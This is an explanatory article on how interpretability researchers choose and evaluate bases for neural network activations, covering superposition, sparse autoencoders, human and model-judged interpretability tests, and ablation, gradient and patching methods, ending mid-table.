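# Criteria for a basis for interpreting neural networks: features people can name and features that affect the output

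## What is a basis for a network's activations, and why does one have to be chosen?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network that labels photographs or continues a text passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. Nobody assigned those numbers a meaning, because they result from weights that an automatic training procedure adjusted until the outputs were good enough. Before researchers can work out what the numbers stand for, they have to decide which quantities to interpret, since the meaning may lie in single numbers or in weighted combinations of them.

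Choosing a basis means choosing the units used to describe a network's activations. Researchers judge that choice mainly by two criteria. People should be able to recognise or name what each unit responds to, and removing or changing a unit should change what the network does.

### Activations as vectors

A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input. If the layer has 500 neurons, the activation is a vector in a 500-dimensional space, with one coordinate axis for each neuron. A basis is a set of directions used to describe such vectors. The neuron basis uses the neurons' own axes. Geometrically, any other 500 directions would also work if none is a combination of the others, because every activation is then a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. Interpretability researchers also use "basis" loosely for sets with more directions than the space has dimensions. A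 feature is whatever one direction of the chosen basis responds to or stands for.

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. A running program's memory, like a network's activations, is a very long list of numbers, and an engineer makes sense of it by dividing it into variables and working out what each one holds. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight in a network describes how one quantity affects another, and nobody can interpret the weight without first knowing what those quantities represent.

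The output of the network does not settle how to make the division. Suppose that a layer produces the activation h and that the next step multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. Let R be any invertible matrix, for instance a rotation. Then

W h = (W R⁻¹)(R h),

because R⁻¹ and R cancel. If h itself comes straight from a linear step, an engineer can build a second network by multiplying the weights that produce h by R and the weights that read it by R⁻¹. The two networks give the same output for every input, yet a coordinate in one is a mixture of coordinates in the other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make this argument about word embeddings, the vectors by which a language model represents words. There is no reason to study the third coordinate of a word embedding rather than some other direction. Meaningful directions may still exist, and a researcher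 can look for one by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

A bad choice of basis can lead to a false conclusion. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example, a network that computes the logical operation AND. Its two hidden units hold the two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) after a rotation by 20 degrees, and its output is the sum of the hidden units minus 1.8, which is positive only when both inputs are true. To test whether the first hidden unit stands for the first input, a researcher can run the network on the input (0, 1), which gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and then overwrite the first unit with 0.60, its value on the input (1, 1). If the unit stood for the first input, the network should now behave as though both inputs were true. But the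 output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which still means "false". If the researcher instead rotates the coordinates back by 20 degrees and makes the same swap along the new first axis, the output is 0.08, which means "true". The network represents its two inputs separately along the new axes, which a researcher who tested only the individual hidden units would miss.

### When the neurons are special

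Most networks are not linear throughout. After multiplying by the weights, many layers apply a simple nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which largely removes the freedom to change basis. A standard example is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It turns the vector (3, −1) into (3, 0). Along the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the same vector has coordinates of about 1.41 and 2.83. Both are positive, so a ReLU applied to them changes nothing, and converting back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). A network rebuilt in this basis would therefore compute something different. The only changes of basis that don't alter the effect of a ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each of them by a positive number.

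Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture singles out its directions like this, and they generally reserve "neuron" for those directions. The usual example is the hidden layer of a feed-forward block in a language model. Olah compares this to a processor whose operations act on whole bytes, where programs tend to store one thing per byte because that is the convenient way to use the hardware.

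A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether single neurons have meanings, but the answer may well be no. Researchers can also describe the activations along other directions, using whichever coordinates are clearest, even though the network applies its ReLU to each neuron separately.

### Local and distributed representation

The idea that single units might not represent meaning on their own is much older than current networks. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local representations, which use one computing element for each entity, from distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element helps to represent many entities.

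Hinton and colleagues argued for distributed representations because of their effect on learning. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees and gorillas are represented by similar patterns over the same units, changing the connections for the chimpanzee pattern also changes the effects of the gorilla pattern, so the network generalises without any extra mechanism. If each animal has its own unit, learning about chimpanzees does not affect the gorilla unit. The drawback of distributed representations is that unrelated items also disturb one another, which Hinton and colleagues called interference. They observed that patterns at right angles to one another would prevent interference entirely, but would also prevent the generalisation.

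They also wrote that a single unit gives the theorist a "handle", an obvious place to attach a name, whereas attaching an arbitrary name to a pattern seems harder.

Smolensky wrote a chapter in the same collection, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986). As Geiger and colleagues summarise it, he proposed that a basis not aligned with individual neurons can reveal interpretable structure that is hard to see in the neurons themselves. Smolensky (1988) later put the underlying hypothesis more strongly, arguing that conscious concepts correspond to complex patterns over many units and that each unit takes part in many of these patterns, so a single unit does not correspond to an everyday concept.

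Two neurons are enough to show how that can happen. Let feature A have the direction (1, 1)/√2 and feature B the direction (1, −1)/√2, and let the activation be (3, 1). To find how strongly each feature is present, multiply the activation by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add:

- feature A: (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83
- feature B: (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41

Conversely, 2.83 units of A contribute (2, 2) to the activation and 1.41 units of B contribute (1, −1), which sum to (3, 1). The first neuron's activation rises with both A and B, while the second's rises with A and falls with B. The features are separate, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each one its own axis. But someone who studied the inputs that excite the first neuron would find two unrelated kinds and might conclude that the network had not separated the features.

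### More features than dimensions

A rotation can help only if there are no more features than dimensions. Suppose the same two-dimensional space holds three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). No two of these directions are at right angles, so a reading along one picks up part of any feature active along the others. The table gives the readings when each active feature has a true strength of 1.

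| Features active | Activation | Readings along A, B, C | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the spurious readings along B and C are negative and a ReLU removes them, so the network recovers A exactly. When A and B are both active, the network recovers each at half its strength. When all three are active, their contributions cancel and the network recovers none of them. Three features can therefore share two dimensions with little error only if they seldom occur together.

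In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. The overlap is tolerable in large layers because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition in very small networks, so it can be the actual structure of a trained network and not merely a convenient way to describe one. They generated artificial inputs whose features were each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features x into a shorter vector, h = W x, and rebuilt them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset. Training penalized errors on some features more heavily than on others. With 20 features and 5 dimensions,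 and with features active nearly all the time, the network kept the five features with the heaviest penalties at right angles and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more elaborate shapes. The same network without the ReLU never stored more than five. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their findings carry over to full-sized networks.

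The overlaps also make weights harder to study. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*) came to see "interference weights" as a central problem in moving from explaining a network's behaviour on one example to explaining the network more broadly.

Researchers often conflate superposition with polysemanticity, which they can observe much more directly. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and superposition is one hypothesis about why this happens. The earlier pair of features at 45 degrees made both neurons polysemantic without superposition, since there were only two features in two dimensions. The difference matters in practice because a rotation can remove that kind of polysemanticity, but no invertible change of coordinates can give three features in a plane an axis each. The abstract of *Local vs distributed representations*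 (2024), by Colin and colleagues, uses "superposition" to mean neurons' tendency to respond to multiple unrelated patterns, which is called polysemanticity here.

### Three ways to compute a new basis

If the neurons will not do, the researcher needs a procedure that finds other directions, and has several to choose from.

The first component in principal component analysis is the direction in which the activations vary most across a set of inputs, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. There can be no more components than dimensions, so they cannot give each feature in superposition its own direction. The method can also fail without superposition. If features A and B in the two-neuron example vary independently and by equal amounts, the variance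 is the same in every direction, so the method cannot distinguish the true pair of directions from any other pair at right angles.

Non-negative matrix factorisation starts from a table of activations, A, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Every entry must be zero or more, as it is after a ReLU. The method approximates A as a product U Vᵀ of two smaller tables, also without negative entries, by minimising the sum of squared differences between A and U Vᵀ. Each column of V is a new direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each direction in one input. The researcher fixes the number of directions in advance. Since nothing can be negative, the directions can add but not cancel, and in practice many entries come out at or near zero. Colin and colleagues obtained their distributed features this way, using an existing tool called CRAFT. The method could never return feature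 B, because its direction, (1, −1)/√2, has a negative entry.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that a researcher trains on the activations of the network under study. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature values z = g(E h + b), where E is a matrix of weights, b an offset and g a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = D z + c, with c a further offset. The columns of D are the learned directions, and together they make up the dictionary, which usually holds many more directions than the layer has neurons. In the common version, training minimises

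‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

summed over a large set of activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the feature values and so pushes most of them to zero, with the number λ setting how hard it pushes. Some such pressure is necessary when directions outnumber dimensions. In the three-feature example, adding the same amount to A, B and C leaves the activation unchanged, so infinitely many sets of values fit it equally well, and the penalty selects a small one. The columns of D also need a limit on their length. Otherwise training could halve every value in z, double the matrix D, and reduce the penalty without having learned anything.

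The dictionary an SAE learns depends on the SAE's design as well as on the network. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, compared three designs. The ReLU version uses the loss above. The JumpReLU version penalises the number of active features instead of their total size, and the TopK version has no penalty but allows at most k features to be active at once. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders suit features that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. TopK works better for features that differ in angle, but it assumes that they all take up the same number of dimensions. Some apparently do not. The days of the week, for example, seem to occupy a two-dimensional plane. When Hindupur and colleagues tested the designs on features that broke these assumptions, the SAEs missed those features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Position*,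 that low reconstruction error with few active features shows that a basis fits the data, but a quite different basis might fit just as well.

### The two criteria

None of these three objectives measures whether a person can understand the resulting directions or whether the network uses them. Researchers hope that directions chosen for variance, non-negativity or sparsity will also have these two properties, but they have to check afterwards.

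In November 2024, Colin and colleagues argued that one representation is a better basis for interpretation than another if its features are easier for people to understand and demonstrably affect the model's decisions. They compared neurons to distributed directions in an image network, using human participants to test how understandable the features were and setting features to zero to measure their effect on the model's decisions.

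Whether people can recognise a feature depends on which inputs activate it, and so on the earlier layers, while its effect on the output depends on the later layers. If the rest of the network just adds the two neurons together, the activation (3, 1) from the earlier example gives an output of 4. Removing feature B leaves (2, 2), which still sums to 4, but removing feature A leaves (1, −1), which sums to 0. Feature B would therefore make no difference to the output even if it responded only to dog snouts and everyone who saw the inputs that activate it named it at once. Feature A determines the output completely, though it might follow a regularity that nobody has a word for.

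Joshi and colleagues hold that a written description which correctly predicts when a feature activates does not confirm that the feature has any causal role. Hinton and colleagues raised a similar worry in 1986 about networks that a designer wires by hand, with a labelled unit for every concept. They warned that the apparent ease of understanding such a network "can often be illusory" if its behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

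## How is it measured whether people can recognise or name a feature?

Researchers use different tests for whether people understand a feature. They can check whether it matches a label on a list drawn up beforehand, whether people who have seen some examples can pick out other inputs that activate it, or whether someone can describe it well enough for a reader to predict when it will be active. A feature that responds to dog snouts would pass almost any such test, but most features are less clear-cut, and a feature can pass one test and fail the others. For example, people may easily spot a certain arrangement of curved lines in new pictures even though it matches no label on the list and nobody can describe it in words.

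### Matching a fixed list of labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for labels in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image network. A neuron in a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in the image, so it produces a map with one activation per position. Bau and colleagues compared the strongly active part of this map with labelled regions of the image. They merged several data sets into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.

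For each neuron, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pass every image in Broden through the network and record the neuron's maps.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole data set.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the region M where the activation is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, with labelled region L, count the pixels that lie in both regions and divide by the number that lie in at least one, adding up over the images: overlap = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

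If the overlap exceeds 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector for that concept. If several concepts pass this threshold, the neuron gets the label with the largest overlap. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its neurons detect.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a neuron's active regions cover 10,000 pixels, dogs cover 30,000, and 2,000 pixels belong to both. The overlap is 2,000/38,000, or about 0.05, so the neuron counts as a "dog detector" although 80% of its active region lies outside the dogs. But a much stricter cut-off could reject accurate detectors of common concepts. An active region that fills 0.5% of the image area cannot have an overlap above 0.1 with a concept that fills 5% of it, even if every active pixel shows the concept. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

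Raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images with a neuron's most active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. The neurons came from AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise scenes. Among neurons that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human descriptions, because Broden had too few suitable names for that layer's simple colours and textures. A low score can therefore mean that Broden lacks the right word.

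### Are neurons easier to label than random directions?

Four years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had reported that individual neurons were no easier to interpret than random directions. They searched a set of held-out images for those with the largest activation along either a neuron's own axis or a random direction. With handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction shared visible properties, such as a rounded upper stroke, just as the top images for a neuron did. Photographs in AlexNet seemed to show the same pattern. Szegedy and colleagues concluded from looking at a few rows of top images that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

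Bau and colleagues tested whether most directions are meaningful by applying a random rotation to the activations of the 256 neurons in conv5, AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. If most directions were meaningful, the 256 rotated directions should have matched about as many concepts as the neurons, but they matched 80% fewer. Smaller rotations reduced the number of matched concepts by less.

The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer can undo it. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained AlexNet's upper layers on rotated activations. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation. When they repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, the number of matched concepts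 dropped in both.

An example from Zhou and colleagues largely explains how Szegedy and colleagues could have seen meaning in random directions. The top images for one rotated direction looked like a highly consistent set of heads, but over the whole data set the direction overlapped with heads less well than the best single neuron did. The few images that activate a direction most strongly can look coherent even when the direction as a whole follows the concept poorly. The 2013 observation may well have been right, but it did not support the conclusion that neurons are no better than random directions.

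The fall under rotation shows that directions matching labelled concepts are uncommon in this layer, and that training placed many of them on or near the neurons' axes, as we would expect if the ReLU gives those axes a special role. It is much weaker evidence that neurons are the best basis available, because a random rotation blends all 256 neurons into every new direction, making it an easy baseline to beat, and the test did not include directions that an algorithm had learned from the activations.

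How well a network performs is also separate from how many of its units match labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. It was 50.5% accurate, against 50.0% for the standard version, but had markedly fewer concept detectors. They suspected that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes of the network's internal representations.

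### Recognising a feature from examples

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a test that needs no labels. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated one unit of an image network on one side of the screen and nine that activated it least on the other. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appeared between the two sets. The participant clicked the one they thought would also strongly activate the unit, indicated their confidence with the same click, and then learned whether they were right.

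Guessing between two options gives 50% correct answers. Participants scored 92% when the reference images were ordinary photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. With no reference images they scored close to 50%, so they could not have succeeded just by picking the more striking photograph. The scores include lucky guesses, so they somewhat overstate how often participants knew the answer. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 92% means that they knew it in 84% of trials and guessed right in half of the rest. A score of 82% means that they knew it in 64% of trials.

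The first experiment had only 10 participants. A second, with 23, gave similar results and found no significant difference between laypeople and people familiar with such networks. The results also differed little between randomly chosen units and units chosen for their apparent clarity.

Participants can recognise a feature in this task without being able to name it. They have to notice what the reference images share and find it again in a new photograph, and they can do this by resemblance alone. Four participants said that their first "gut feeling" about the synthetic images was more reliable. When Borowski and colleagues later looked through the difficult units, they found some that corresponded to no human concept, and they were often surprised that participants had still picked the right image.

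Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with a program. It measures the visual similarity between each new photograph and the nine strongly activating ones, then chooses the closest match. The program produces no words, yet its accuracy was often close to perfect. It predicted people's choices reasonably well for the early layers of a network but less well for the later ones, where people probably use something beyond this kind of similarity.

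Participants may also answer correctly by matching the kind of object shown instead of the pattern that drives the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tried to control for this confound in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, the retitled 2026 version of their comparison between neurons and distributed directions. The paper defines interpretability as visual coherence, meaning that people can recognise a common pattern in a unit's top images and generalise it to new ones. By this definition, a feature can be perfectly interpretable even if no one can name it.

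*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the task to compare nine image networks, with more than 130,000 responses on 767 units and 30 participants for each unit. If everyone guessed, 20 or more of the 30 participants would still answer correctly for about one unit in twenty, so a score for a single unit is rather imprecise. With photographs as references, participants answered correctly around 80% of the time for all nine networks. Accuracy was no higher for larger networks or those trained on more data, and it was slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, the oldest.

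That 80% applies only to extreme cases, because the two photographs in each trial came from the very top and bottom of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks with less extreme pairs, drawn for instance from around the 99th percentile of activation, and performance fell sharply. With synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. The units that people found easiest in the original version did not reliably stay easy in the harder ones. People can evidently learn what activates a unit most strongly without learning how it responds to other images.

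### Describing a feature in words

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly seven thousand units of GoogLeNet with human participants would cost about $25,000, and a sparse autoencoder may have millions of features. To test features in language models, researchers have mostly used other language models instead of people.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to 2023 work by Bills and colleagues, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Researchers run a large body of text through the network and record where the feature is active. They show some of the activating passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what the passages have in common. A second model, or the same one in a fresh session, uses the description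 to predict how active the feature will be on each token (a word or piece of a word) of text that the explainer did not see. The explanation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 if the description doesn't help.

Many researchers now ask the second model, often called the judge, the simpler question of whether the feature activates in a given passage. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, describe the procedure used in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. The explainer receives 15 activating passages of 21 tokens each. The judge then receives the description and 14 new passages, four from places where the feature is active and ten chosen at random. The score is the fraction of passages that the judge classifies correctly. Random passages seldom activate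 a typical SAE feature. If none of the ten does, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 71%, without using the description.

A judge can use a feature's description to tell activating passages from random ones even when the description is too broad. In an invented example, a feature responds to the names of rivers. One explainer describes it as "names of rivers" and another as "places". The four activating passages mention rivers such as the Danube and the Mekong, while the ten random ones are about cookery, football and tax law, and happen to mention no places. Both descriptions lead the judge to the right answer every time. If the random passages were instead about mountains, cities and lakes, only "names of rivers" would still let the judge pick out the activating passages.

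| Judge's basis for answering | Correct with random passages | Correct with passages about other places |
|---|---|---|
| "names of rivers" | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| "places" | 14 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| always answers "no" | 10 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The description "places" does worse than no description on the harder passages. The easy version could not distinguish the two descriptions because it contained no near misses.

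It helps to report precision and recall instead of a single score. Precision is the share of passages matching a description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating passages that match the description. In the harder test, "places" has perfect recall but a precision of only 4/14. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied these measures to 300 neuron descriptions written by GPT-4, all with correlation scores of at least 0.8. Even a score that high was only meant to show that a description covered most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

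A good score does not guarantee that a feature represents a single concept either. If a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, the description "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" predicts its activations very well. People can put this feature into words, but it is still polysemantic.

### The trouble with top examples

Easy negative examples hide descriptions that are too broad. A description can also be too narrow without anyone noticing if the positive examples all come from the top of the feature's range. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found labels that were too narrow in published SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open language model. One feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", so it was also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral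 with "casket" instead. This label would have scored perfectly on a test whose positive examples were all about coffee. Another feature, whose label mentioned exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was equally active on the exposure of a photograph.

The obvious remedy is to show the explainer a wider range of examples, but this can make its descriptions too general. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the top examples alone were concise and specific but missed much of what activated the feature. When they drew examples evenly from each tenth of the activation range, some descriptions became too broad to be meaningful. They settled on 40 random activating passages per feature. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites findings that explanations based only on the highest activations are also easy to manipulate.

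### What newer scores change

Paulo and colleagues proposed several scores that need less computation. In detection, the judge predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the judge receives a passage with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are in the right places. A description that identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so comparing the two scores can expose a partial description. Two other scores don't use a judge's verdict. One measures whether the description makes activating text easier for a language model to predict, and the other compares numerical representations of the description and the passage.

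The score from yes-or-no questions still depends on which passages the researcher draws. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, consider a feature that responds to Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither. A description that mentions only Socrates then appears perfect, because the judge correctly answers "no" for every passage.

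Their alternative, called DAME, sorts inputs into low, medium and high activation for each feature. The judge sees one passage from each group and has to rank all three using only the description. Guessing succeeds one time in six. A good description therefore has to cover how strongly the feature activates as well as whether it does. Zhang and Wang tested DAME on 80 artificial features, giving each a correct description and one that swapped the causes of high and medium activation. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80, while yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22. But ranking does not by itself supply near misses, so if the low-activation passage is about cookery, the descriptions "places" and "names of rivers" will still score equally well.

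Repeating a measurement should also give roughly the same score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this for four scores on SAEs from two language models. They varied the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. Together, these factors accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. For the correlation score on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable score overall, while fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed.

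Scores for individual features were the least stable. For three of the four scores, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many features varied less, with mean detection scores on the smaller model staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. A comparison between neurons and learned directions is therefore more trustworthy when it averages over many features and uses the same texts, prompts and judge for both. Such a comparison still doesn't show whether features of an untrained network would score just as well.

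## How is it measured whether a feature matters to the output?

Explanation scores depend only on what activates a feature. To find out whether the feature matters to the output, researchers change its value, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the output before and after. They can also use gradients to estimate the effect of such a change. In the formulas below, z is the value of a feature on one input, and m is a number that summarises the output, such as the score the network gives the correct answer.

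A small example shows how far the methods can disagree. Suppose the output depends on two features, a and b, through

y = min(1, a + b),

and both features equal 1. Their sum is 2, but the output cannot exceed 1, so y = 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network like this to show how common measures of importance fail. A single ReLU is enough to produce it, because min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s).

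### Removing a feature

Ablation replaces the feature's value with a constant r:

importance = m(with z) − m(with r in place of z).

Ablation replaces a feature's value z with a value r, which is 0 in zero ablation and the feature's average over a set of inputs in mean ablation. For a neuron, the researcher overwrites one coordinate of the activation h. For a learned direction d, the researcher replaces h with h − (z − r)d, which preserves the other features and any part of h that the dictionary did not reconstruct.

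In the example, setting a to zero gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the output doesn't change, and the same is true of b. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. Someone who ablated the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The features are redundant, meaning that either one alone is enough to produce the full output.

Redundancy also occurs in real networks. GPT-2 completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", partly using a few attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. When researchers ablate these heads, others that normally contribute little start to copy the name instead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) reports that in one study, such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation would then show only about 30%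 of the original component's contribution.

Zero ablation removes a feature entirely, whereas mean ablation removes only its variation over the chosen inputs. A feature that equals 1 on all of those inputs therefore has no importance under mean ablation, even if setting it to 0 would ruin the output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends choosing the method according to the question. For the sentence about John and Mary, zero ablation can reveal what makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences isolates what makes it produce the right name.

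However, the mean is not always neutral. If a and b are each 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, both means are 0.5. Mean ablation of both features then gives min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so even the pair appears not to matter on this input. An inserted value can also distort the computation in later layers and make a component look more important than it is. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this effect spoofing. The paper proposes inserting whichever constant gives the lowest loss over the data, which reduces spoofing but may not eliminate it.

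### Estimating the effect from gradients

Ablation needs a separate run for every feature, which is slow for a dictionary with millions of them. Gradient times input needs only one backward pass through the network for all features together:

importance ≈ z · ∂m/∂z.

The gradient ∂m/∂z is the rate at which the output changes as z changes. Multiplying it by z predicts the effect of zero ablation, assuming this rate stays constant as z goes to zero. The prediction is exact if the output is linear in the feature.

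In the example, the sum a + b is well above 1, so small changes to either feature leave the output at 1. Both gradients are zero, and each feature scores 0. This is called saturation, where the output is flat around the current input even though it depends on the features further away. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that the gradient is zero at a point, that the output does not depend on the feature anywhere near that point, and that the output does not depend on the feature at all. For a, the first two are true and the third is false.

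Gradient times input can also greatly overestimate a feature's effect on the output. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that subtracts 10 from its input and then applies a ReLU. If the input is 10.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 10.1, about a hundred times the output. If the input is 9.9, the estimate is 0. In the 2026 version of their study, Colin and colleagues nevertheless used gradient times input to compare how much neurons and distributed directions matter, citing earlier evidence that it measures importance faithfully inside a network.

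Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline z′ to the actual values z. The score of feature i is

(zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂zᵢ dt, with the gradient taken at z′ + t(z − z′).

With a baseline of zero, both features in the example equal t along the path. Until t reaches 0.5, their sum is below 1 and each gradient is 1. After that, both gradients are 0. Each gradient therefore integrates to 0.5, so each feature scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the full change in output between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the scores always add up to the full change, and that features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.

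Other ways of dividing the credit are defensible. Suppose the output is the smaller of two feature values, 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the feature with value 1. If a researcher instead switches the features from zero to their actual values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over the two possible orders, each feature gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

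The result also depends on the path along which the values change. For features inside a language model, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that moves one feature from its value on a contrasting input to its actual value while everything else stays fixed. If a moves from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1, the output never changes, so this formula gives 0, as ablation does.

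### Swapping activations between two inputs

Activation patching replaces a feature's value with its value on another input, while ablation replaces it with zero or its mean. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument for preferring patching, that ablation takes the model too far from activations it can actually have. For instance, a feature that is always 0 or 1 may have a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes.

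Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate activation patching with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting selected activations with the stored ones. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten activations carry information about the landmark. This comparison does not detect components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as any that indicate that a place name should follow. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead reveal where the model represents the language.

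One of the two prompts usually counts as clean and the other as corrupted, and the researcher can patch in either direction. Denoising copies a clean value into the corrupted run, to test whether it is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the effect as a fraction:

effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

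A score of 1 means full restoration of the behaviour, and 0 means none. Noising copies a value from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the clean value is necessary for the behaviour.

Suppose the output is 1 if feature a or feature b is 1, and 0 otherwise. The clean input has a = b = 1, and the corrupted input has a = b = 0. Copying a = 1 into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. Copying a = 0 into the clean run changes nothing, because b is still 1. Feature a is therefore sufficient for an output of 1 but not necessary. If the corrupted input had a = 0 and b = 1 instead, both runs would output 1, so there would be no difference to trace.

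The table compares this network with two others. All three output 1 when both features are 1, and 0 when both are 0.

| Test of feature a | min(1, a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output lost by setting a to zero | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
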